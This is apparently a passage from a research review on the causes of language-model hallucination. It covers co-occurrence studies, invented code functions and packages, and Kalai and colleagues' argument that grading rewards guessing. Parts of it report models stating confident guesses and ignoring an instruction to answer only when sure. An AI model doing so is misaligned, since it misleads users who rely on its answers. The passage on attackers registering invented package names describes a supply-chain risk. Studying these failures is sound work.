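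Interpreting the 38% requires knowing how often a wrong answer with no special connection to the subject would have the higher count. Random candidates would be too weak a baseline, because a model may prefer common answers for every subject. A better baseline would swap wrong answers between subjects within the same relation. For example, Tim Mitchell would be assigned a wrong birthplace that GPT-J had given for someone else, and the researchers would check whether that place shared more documents with him than Detroit did. Only an excess over the rate for swapped answers would be evidence that the pairing with the particular subject matters, and the comparison should be made separately for each row of the table. Kang and Choi report no baseline of this kind.

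*PretrainRL* (2026) describes how a model could come to ignore the subject. Training should teach it the probability of an answer given both the subject and the relation:

P(answer | subject, relation)

When a few facts are hundreds of times more frequent than others of the same type, the model may instead learn a shortcut:

P(answer | relation)

A learned shortcut that associates an answer with a type of question would explain a general preference for London as a birthplace. London would also be a sensible guess for someone the model had no information about.

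Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, show why the baseline matters. They wrote several versions of the same multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. When the wrong options were random, models chose from the more popular half about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. In another version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. Abdallah and colleagues report that 99.8% of the errors five models made on a subset of these questions were choices of a more popular option, but the design allowed almost no other kind of error.

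Replacing random wrong options with popular ones lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 44.9% with random options and 45.5% with popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Popularity misled the two stronger models only moderately, and the test didn't measure whether the popular options were associated with the subjects of the questions.

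Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured both popularity and co-occurrence. They asked six models who had directed a film, who had performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Because they had no access to the training data, they counted shared Wikipedia articles instead. Depending on the topic, 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did, which is close to Kang and Choi's 38%. But typical wrong answers had no such advantage:

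| Median for ChatGPT's errors | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles shared by the subject and the wrong answer | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Articles shared by the subject and the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |

An entity's popularity score is based on the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were mostly well-known cities, and it often repeated them, with only 13 different cities for every 100 errors, as one would expect if the player had little effect on the model's answer. Its wrong answers about film directors were mostly unique, and the typical one was less widely known than the right director, so neither fame nor co-occurrence explains the typical error about films.

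The counts are also uncertain, because a name can refer to more than one person or thing. Gottesman and colleagues tested such text searches and found that as few as 27% of the retrieved passages were about the intended entity. A search for "Buffalo" finds passages about both the city and the football team, but misses those that refer to the team only as "the Bills". Tim Mitchell is a common name, so the documents linking it with London may be about several men. A model could also confuse these men, and its error would then come from mistaken identity.

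### Tracing wrong answers in open training data

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count what's in it. Studies that trace errors to their source rely on smaller models whose developers do publish it, mainly OLMo and RedPajama. Tracing tools have improved a good deal since 2023. *OLMoTrace* (2025), for instance, finds passages in OLMo's training data that match its output word for word. A user can open the matching document and check whether it supports the claim. A match shows that a phrase was in the data, but not how often the right answer appeared or whether the phrase influenced the model.

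*HALoGEN* (2025) examined 500 cases in which OLMo or a Llama model named the wrong school or university for a US senator, and searched training data for the correct answer. Llama's training data isn't public, so the study used C4, a large web collection, instead. For the Llama models, the correct school was often in C4. These errors therefore can't all be due to facts missing from the data, although a fact that appears only once or twice may still be too rare to learn. Co-occurrence also fails to explain some errors, since models in the same study invented meetings between historical figures whose names rarely appeared in the same document.

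Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) link errors to training counts most closely, in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*. They first searched each prompt for a trigger, the set of words that most reliably reproduced the error when the other words changed. In one case, GPT-4o was given a link to a research paper and described a different, much more famous one on a training method called Adam. It made the same mistake when random words surrounded a similar link.

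Sun and colleagues compared these triggers with Dolma, the dataset used to train OLMo-7B. For each trigger, they measured what share of the documents containing it also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The errors included biographies, academic references and software packages, so the link isn't limited to one type of fact.

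This is better evidence than a list of examples, but it has a similar weakness to the 38% figure, because the search is designed to select the words most closely tied to the error. Unlike PMI, the measure also doesn't discount answers that are common throughout Dolma. The correlation only involves wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the right answers had weaker links to the prompt.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested how well the frequency of phrases in training data separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They counted short phrases from questions and answers in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, then scored the counts on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's phrases scored only about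 0.6, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored higher. Answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong, which fits a preference for common answers. But the study counted phrases separately, so it did not measure how often a subject and an answer appeared together.

Model behaviour can follow co-occurrence closely in one task but not in another, even when both tasks concern the same thing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 models with phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether they continued in the past tense or in the present or future. They took the year at which a model switched tense as its estimate of the current year, and compared it with the year implied by counts of years and verb tenses in the training data, which came in two stages. After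 the first stage, the models switched at 2021 or 2022, while the counts implied 2017 or 2020, depending on the method. After the second, the switch year and the year implied by the counts were both 2023 or 2024.

The same models did not follow the counts this way when stating the current year. Before any training on conversations, their average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, while the most common year in the data was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. They also gave each answer a probability of only about 5%, which looks more like guessing than a strong association. After training on conversations in which 2023 was the most common year, they consistently answered 2023.

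In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the strength of associations behind right and wrong answers. Models had to choose which of two people matched a description, and one clue often applied to both. For example, Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart both recorded for Warner Bros., but another clue ruled out Clapton. A model that chose Clapton anyway may have associated the label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

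Tong and colleagues tested this idea with questions about scientists. They blanked out a clue, such as an award or a university, and measured how far the model's preference between the two candidates moved. The average shift was 0.45 for questions the model got wrong and 0.50 for those it got right. They also asked the model to describe each candidate and compared how often it mentioned the clue for each. The difference was about 34 percentage points for wrong answers and 32 for right ones. Strong associations were therefore about as common when the model was wrong as when it was right.

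The two groups differed more in whether the clues agreed. Pairs of clues pointed to opposite candidates in 19% of cases when the answer was wrong and in 14% when it was right. A high count for the wrong answer therefore does not explain an error by itself, because the outcome also depends on how strongly the rest of the question supports the right answer.

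## Code that calls functions and packages which do not exist

In studies of factual recall, a name such as Tim Mitchell can refer to several people, which makes counts of that name in the training data hard to interpret. In code, however, a program fails if it calls a function by a slightly wrong name, so researchers can usually tell whether a model has invented one.

An *application programming interface*, or API, is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs. In studies of code models, "an API" also means a single such function. A *package* is a bundle of code that a programmer can install with one command. A *package registry* is a public service that stores packages under unique names. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm.

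A package registry is a finite list, so a computer can check any name against it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while a model writes an installation command, blocking every token that could not lead to a listed name. Invented packages in these commands fell to zero for all five models tested. But the method doesn't check whether a package suits the task, so it may simply replace an invented name with an unsuitable real one.

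Researchers can check a model's function calls against the documentation, which lists each function's name and the arguments it accepts. Code has no customary way of expressing doubt, so unless the model adds a comment, a call to a function that doesn't exist looks as certain as any other. Nearly all these errors are therefore confabulations.

### Rare functions and private functions

The best-known test of invented functions is CloudAPIBench, from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024). Each of its 622 short Python tasks requires a call to one function of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt contains the set-up code and a comment describing what the next line should do, and stops just before the call. To estimate how familiar each function would be to a model, Jain and colleagues counted how often its name appeared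 in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code. They called a function low-frequency if it appeared up to 10 times, medium-frequency if it appeared 11 to 100 times, and high-frequency if it appeared more than 100 times.

The table shows the share of valid calls for four of the twelve models, all of them now old.

| Model | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
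|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 79.5% | 26.7% | 4.5% |

General programming skill did not make up for unfamiliarity. GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, but got most of the rare functions wrong. Jain and colleagues also sorted the rare-function failures of the largest model in each of five families. Between 53% and 59% were calls to something that doesn't exist, and most of the others used the right function with the wrong arguments.

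In one example, the task, given in a comment, was to get the latest upgrade details for a "compose deployment". The right function was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The model seems to have built this name from the words of the comment, in the style of the library's real functions. It had probably learned that functions tend to be named after what they do, rather than a pairing between the task and that particular name, which may never have appeared in training.

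Jain and colleagues then put the right function's name and arguments in the prompt, and StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls across all tasks rose from 42% to 87%. As the guessing view predicts, the model mostly stopped making mistakes once it had the missing information. Calls were also more often invalid when a model gave a lower probability to the least likely part of the function's name. Many of the invented calls were therefore uncertain guesses, although nothing in the code showed this.

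Documentation for the wrong function had the opposite effect. When the retrieved documentation was right only half the time, GPT-4o's share of valid calls to common functions fell from 94% to 55%. As in Kassner and Schütze's experiment with misleading words, text in the prompt kept the model from producing a fact it could otherwise recall. The model may just have copied from the prompt, so this is weak evidence about associations learned in training.

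Functions in private code are an extreme case, because a model has normally never seen them. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on 200 calls from an internal Huawei project, half to third-party libraries and half to functions defined in the project. The models produced faulty calls in 12.75% of the third-party cases and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. Many of the faulty calls were to functions that don't exist, but the measure also covers misuse of real ones.

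Even with a list of valid functions in the prompt, an average of 44% of the project-specific calls were faulty. The absence of function names from the prompt therefore explains a large part of the problem but not all of it. The remaining errors might come from patterns learned in training, or from small models having trouble choosing from the list and filling in the arguments.

Chen and colleagues describe a public Java project in which CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact` where the right function was `willReact`, even though its prompt included similar code from the project. That code didn't include the file that defined `willReact`. Java programmers commonly begin the name of a function that returns a stored value with "get", and the model may have followed this convention because it lacked the right name.

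### Outdated functions in outdated code

Renamed functions offer a better test of association because a model has often seen both the old and new names. A library's developers *deprecate* a function when they advise programmers to stop using it, often because they plan to remove it. Programs that still call it may work for years and then fail. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), which tests ways of editing a model to correct calls to deprecated functions, cites an earlier finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of these calls. Public code therefore still contains many examples of the old names.

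Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, such as `torch.lstsq` and its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each piece off just before the line with the call, and had seven models continue it.

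The models used either function of the pair in only 9% to 23% of their continuations. When they did, their choice depended heavily on the surrounding code. The models used the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time if the original programmer had used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time if the programmer had used the replacement. The models could evidently produce many of the newer names, so unfamiliarity with the replacements was not the only reason they chose the older ones.

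Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two names in the six models that allowed this. On average, the deprecated function was more probable after outdated code, and the replacement was more probable after up-to-date code. To see how the two kinds of code differed, they listed the variables and function calls in each. On average, the lists for a pair shared only 27% of their names. Some of the names that differ could be cues that the models associate with one version or the other.

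This is the closest that research on code has come to measuring an association, but there are other explanations. The test code was public, so a model may have memorised some of it. Outdated code can also be a good reason to use an outdated function, if the project depends on an old version of the library. One of the test programs begins by checking that the installed version is recent enough for the new function, and a model could sensibly take such clues into account.

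Telling the model which function to use would remove this ambiguity. Wang and colleagues inserted a prompt that pointed to the replacement, but this did not reliably correct the calls. Forcing the new name into the output and letting the model complete the line fixed more than 85% of them in the open models. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) runs a larger test based on the same idea, describing the updated function in the prompt and measuring whether the model uses it at all. A model that keeps using the old name after reading the new one is not missing the information, so its error is better evidence for the association view.

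### Invented packages

An invented package name is a security risk as well as an error. An attacker can register the name and upload malware, which a programmer who trusts the model will then install. Researchers therefore withhold most of the invented names they find.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented packages. It had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages they recommended existed. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extended this work to Rust, which has its own package registry.

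Spracklen and colleagues leave the causes open, but several of their results bear on the two explanations. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A strong association should produce names that recur every time, while names that never recur look more like guesses among many candidates. But a recurring name doesn't prove that the model learned a pairing, because the model may also assemble the same name from the words of the prompt each time.

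About 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This is surprising if co-occurrence determines the name, because several of the models belonged to the same family and had probably learned from mostly the same data. Some of these names may be guesses that even the same model would rarely repeat.

Another 8.7% of the names invented for Python were real JavaScript packages. A model may have associated the task with the package strongly enough to produce its name even when the code was in Python. But npm held 5.1 million packages at the time, about nine times as many as PyPI, so some plausible names would match an npm package by chance. Only 0.17% of the names belonged to packages that had been deleted from PyPI.

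Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages. Three of them classified more than 75% of the names correctly, including names they had invented. These models had some information that a name was doubtful but still wrote it into the code, as the guessing view predicts.

### Names that several models invent

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts and newer models. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had the second-highest rate, at 4.80%.

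These rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, but the comparison is loose. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages were needed, whereas Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements in the responses.

Import statements often cause false alarms because a package and its module can have different names. A programmer installs `scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as inventions and relied on outdated package lists. The November 2026 version excludes known import names and checks the rest against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds. It also accounts for whether a package existed when the model generated its name. These corrections lowered every model's measured rate of inventions by about a fifth.

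In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with modules that come with the programming language. These aren't in the registry because nobody needs to install them, and counting them as invented raised the measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Although the lookup is exact, the rate is only accurate if researchers check the right name against the right list.

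All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for Python. The corrections had removed 26 others that came only from correct import statements. The 104 names are about 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. Part of this concentration is expected, since a frequently invented name has more chances to appear in all five models.

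Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. The first is shared training text. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and companies that collect similar public text will train their models on the same mistake. This is the simplest form of the association view, in which the wrong name repeatedly appears beside the task.

The other proposed cause is that models extend naming conventions too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, lets programs import from `@ember/service`, and many real npm packages have names in this form. But the code for `@ember/service` comes inside Ember's main package, so there is nothing to install under that name. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which doesn't exist, alongside the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. (Outsiders can't register either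 of the missing names, because their prefixes belong to existing projects.)

A model that extends a naming convention is also relying on a regularity in its training data, but the name it produces doesn't have to appear in any document, so removing documents with the wrong name would make little difference. The model would need to learn the right name, or learn to assign less confidence to names it has assembled itself.

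The Python results are consistent with this second cause. Every model invented package names more often in Python (4.38% to 5.95% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.67% to 2.93%). Churilov suggests that Python's less uniform naming gives models more ways to form a plausible but wrong name. It is hard to say how many names each cause explains without access to the training data. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most similar errors, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented. Churilov can't tell whether they learned from the same text or arrived at these names independently.

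### Invented names in the training data

*HALoGEN* gave models programming questions from Stack Overflow, collected the Python imports that were missing from PyPI, and searched for those names in training text. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of the 29 distinct names (72%) occurred in C4, which again stood in for Llama's unpublished training data. This was the highest share among eight models. OLMo was the only model whose own training data was available, and 28 of its 73 names (38%) occurred there.

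The study then examined documents containing some of these names. In some documents, the name referred to a file in a programmer's own project, which code in that project could import but nobody else could install. In others, it referred to a deprecated package or to a class or function inside another package, or it appeared in a program written in a different language. The model may have learned a name that worked in its original setting and then used it where it didn't.

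Some of the names were modules whose package has a different name in the registry. Importing such a module can be correct, so some of these "invented packages" may not be errors by Churilov's corrected standard.

The 72% also lacks a baseline. Many invented names consist of ordinary programming words, and some would occur in a collection as large as C4 whether or not the model had learned them there. A fair comparison would include equally plausible names that no model produced. Even a large difference would show only that models tend to repeat names they have read, not that those names had appeared with the kind of task in the prompt.

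### Separating co-occurrence from frequency

Most research on code therefore shows that frequency matters, but little of it measures co-occurrence directly. CloudAPIBench counts how often the right function appears, but not how often a wrong one appears in similar code. Errors on rare functions would be expected whether the cause is frequency or co-occurrence, because a model that has seldom seen a function knows it less well and also associates it only weakly with the task.

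Further training can change how often models invent packages, but so far it has not isolated the cause. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on responses from which they had removed all invented packages. The share of packages it invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its success rate on HumanEval also fell, from 51% to 25%. The training strengthened real names and weakened invented ones at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Some of the same researchers have since tried making a model unlearn invented names.

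A more direct test could use existing models, because renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. Researchers could take outdated code like that used by Wang and colleagues and find the variable names with the highest PMI with the deprecated function in The Stack v2. They would replace those names with neutral ones, and rename an equal number of other variables in a control version. If models switched to the newer function only after the first change, the association with those names would have been causing the error. The test would need a model trained on The Stack v2, such as StarCoder2, so that the counts describe the model's own training data.

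Training small models from scratch would give a stronger test. Researchers could write two made-up libraries and a set of programs that use them, then train one model on each of two versions of that set. The right function for a task and a wrong one would each appear as often in one version as in the other. The wrong function would appear in programs that closely resemble the task in one version, and in unrelated programs in the other. Because the frequencies would be the same, any difference in how often the models called the wrong function would come from co-occurrence.

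Repeating the experiment with more and more examples of the right function would distinguish between the two views. If association can override knowledge, the model trained on the misleading programs should keep calling the wrong function even when it has seen enough examples for the other model to learn the right one. If association only steers guesses, the two models should make different mistakes while the right function is rare, and this difference should disappear once both have learned it.

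## The rival explanation from rare facts and rewarded guessing

Many of the invented functions and packages in code look like guesses by a model that hasn't learned the right name. The guessing view extends this explanation to falsehoods in general. It uses a statistical argument to explain why a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, produces falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. It uses a separate argument about tests to explain why the falsehoods survive *post-training*, when developers turn the base model into an assistant.

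### Why a good predictor produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model will state something false. Their theorem covers *arbitrary facts*, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Sums aren't arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers it has never seen.

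The assumptions are deliberately generous to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world doesn't change, and no prompt contains a misleading question. False statements far outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

The argument starts with the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It gives the probability that the next document will contain a fact not seen so far, which is roughly the share of existing documents whose fact appears only once. If we remove one document at random, its fact is missing from the rest of the collection only if no other document contains it. The share of such documents therefore measures how often a document adds a new fact to the others.

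The next step uses calibration, in a sense that applies to what a model writes. Group all possible statements by the probability that the model will produce them. The model is calibrated if each group is as common in real text as in the model's output. If 20% of new documents contain unseen facts, a calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false. So:

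rate of false statements ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − small corrections

A model could avoid errors by only repeating sentences from its training data, but it would then give new facts zero probability and predict new text badly. Kalai and Vempala also showed that the limit can't be much higher in general, by describing an artificial model that mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements. This model is nearly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the singleton share.

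The training loss gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Suppose that the statements to which a model assigns high probability make up 80% of real text but only 70% of its output. Scaling up the probability of all those statements would lower the loss, so successful training should close the gap. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. But the theorem uses a different kind of calibration, which is hard to measure in a real model.

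### Birthdays as a worked example

Kalai and colleagues apply the limit to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Suppose the data contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The theorem uses the singleton share of statements, which is 20% here. If everyone else's birthday appears 20 times, the remaining 80 million statements cover only 4 million people, so singletons make up 83% of the people.

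The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 20 million singletons, so the errors need not be about them. The singleton share estimates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the model has *never* seen, provided that people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. For each of those people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so a model that guesses their birthdays at random will be wrong on 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions.

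The guaranteed minimum is lower than the singleton share, because the 2025 version of the theorem subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and any miscalibration, where N is the number of training statements. For a perfectly calibrated model, this leaves about 18% with 100 million statements, less than 8% with a million, and nothing with 10,000. The simplest form of the 2024 theorem guarantees nothing for birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, which is 300/364 here and exceeds the singleton share. It is better suited to facts such as lunches, which have far more possible falsehoods.

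### Writing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues also extend the argument beyond arbitrary facts by linking the task of producing true statements to that of distinguishing them from false ones.

Imagine a test that consists half of true statements, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half of random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements and δ for miscalibration at that threshold, the result is:

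error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers both ways of misjudging a statement. If the model labels a falsehood valid, it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If the model labels a true statement invalid, it gives it a low probability. When low-probability statements make up much of real text, a calibrated model must write them equally often, and most of the ones it writes are false because falsehoods are so numerous. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

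For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which gives an error rate of one half on the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, when the model writes a date. Random guessing produces errors at about that rate.

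This version also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted letters reliably.

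The broader the theory becomes, the less it rules out association as a cause. A strong pairing that makes a false statement look valid would also increase a model's errors on the test, and the formula applies whatever causes those errors. The association view disagrees more sharply with the narrower claim that models err because they lack the fact.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. (*Nature* published a version of their work in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. If two models know the same things but only one admits uncertainty, the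 one that guesses instead will score higher.

The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that it was guessing despite the instructions.

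Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

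| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A model that is 80% confident should answer under the first three rules and abstain under the last. The model needs to be told the penalty because the best level of caution depends on it.

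The grading argument rests on a proof about incentives and a survey of tests. It doesn't include an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on hallucination. The captioning models trained to maximise CIDEr provide some independent support, since most hallucinated more after the training.

### The bound in small experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the statistical argument by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They trained simple models on 10,000 film records at a time, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and had each model generate 10,000 more. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Language models they trained further on written biographies followed the same general pattern.

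Hallucination rose only about half as fast as the singleton share. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose too and the theorem subtracts it. But Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so they use the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect. They also reduced hallucination by repeating some of the training examples, which made the models less calibrated. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

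The film experiment also shows how rare facts and co-occurrence can work together. The simple models were *bigram* models, which choose each item using only counts of what followed the previous item in training. A false record is therefore a new combination of neighbouring pairs that each occurred in training. For example, the model might go from a director to a correct genre, then to the year of someone else's film in that genre. The singleton share predicts how often this happens, but every step in the false record comes from co-occurrence. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two influences, because data with more singletons also tends to contain more distinct films, and so more ways to combine them wrongly.

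### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Larger models also do worse on rare facts than on common ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. They used software that identifies people and places instead of matching names alone, which reduces the Tim Mitchell problem. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

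Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the facts with the fewest relevant documents. Models also stopped doing worse on rare facts when the prompt included the right paragraph from Wikipedia. Supplying the missing information likewise removed much of the difficulty with the cloud functions in CloudAPIBench.

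The retraining experiment provides causal evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because the first model already answered those poorly. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps, so a small part of the fall may reflect a weaker model overall.

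This shows that models need the documents, but it doesn't show which of the two views is right, because deleting the documents about Dante and Florence removes statements of the fact and also weakens the association between the names. When the two names shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy, so the names appearing together matters. Deleting documents that link Dante with some other city would have tested more directly where wrong answers come from.

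### Meetings between people who never met

A result from *HALoGEN* is harder for a simple co-occurrence account to explain. The benchmark asks models to describe 1,500 "famous meetings" between people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The study took 100 invented meetings from each of three models, OLMo, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B, and searched training text for documents that mentioned both people, again using C4 as a substitute for the Llama models. Such documents were rare, so the models could hardly have learned a strong association between the two names.

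The prompt named both people and presupposed that they had met, so the model only had to continue in the style of other accounts of famous meetings. Models learn that style, too, from regularities in text. The result therefore counts against the idea that a frequent pairing of the two names caused the error, but not against every explanation based on association.

A model that recalled when both people lived could work out that they never met, so an invented meeting isn't a simple case of missing facts either. The rate of invention varied widely between models. GPT-4, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 70B turned down essentially all of the requests, while OLMo accepted 66% and Mistral 7B 68%. *HALoGEN* suggests that post-training may explain the high refusal rates. Model size doesn't explain them, because Llama-2 13B accepted 27% of the requests and the smaller Llama-2 7B accepted essentially none.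 These rates are approximate, because another language model judged the answers and agreed with human checks 83% of the time.

### How often a model errs and which answer it gives

The two views are compatible as long as the statistical limit explains how often a model is wrong and co-occurrence helps explain which wrong answer it gives.

Suppose that 20% of the questions in a test ask for the birthplace of someone missing from the training data, and that 10% of these people were born in London. A model that picks at random from 1,000 towns will get nearly all of these questions wrong, which adds almost 20 percentage points to its error rate. A model that always answers "London" will get about a tenth of them right, so it adds only 18 points. Its learned preference for London makes it slightly more accurate, but all its wrong answers to these questions are "London", so someone who examined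 only the errors might conclude that London's frequency had caused them.

Birthplaces are not arbitrary in the theorem's strict sense, because some are more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala accept that models might hallucinate less about people with predictable habits, since a model can learn the pattern. So on the guessing view, associations often help a model guess correctly.

In another example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title that was plausible for a computer scientist in Kalai's field. The models had evidently learned what such titles look like, but they either lacked the actual title or failed to retrieve it.

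### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, though several writers have reached that conclusion and the title of the 2024 paper suggests it. A program that answered from a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their limit applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can undo the calibration. In a summary for OpenAI, they add that no model will ever be fully accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining.

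This reply also narrows what the theorem explains. Users mostly deal with post-trained models, and the singleton share guarantees no minimum error rate for those. Their errors have to be explained by the grading argument, which has less evidence behind it.

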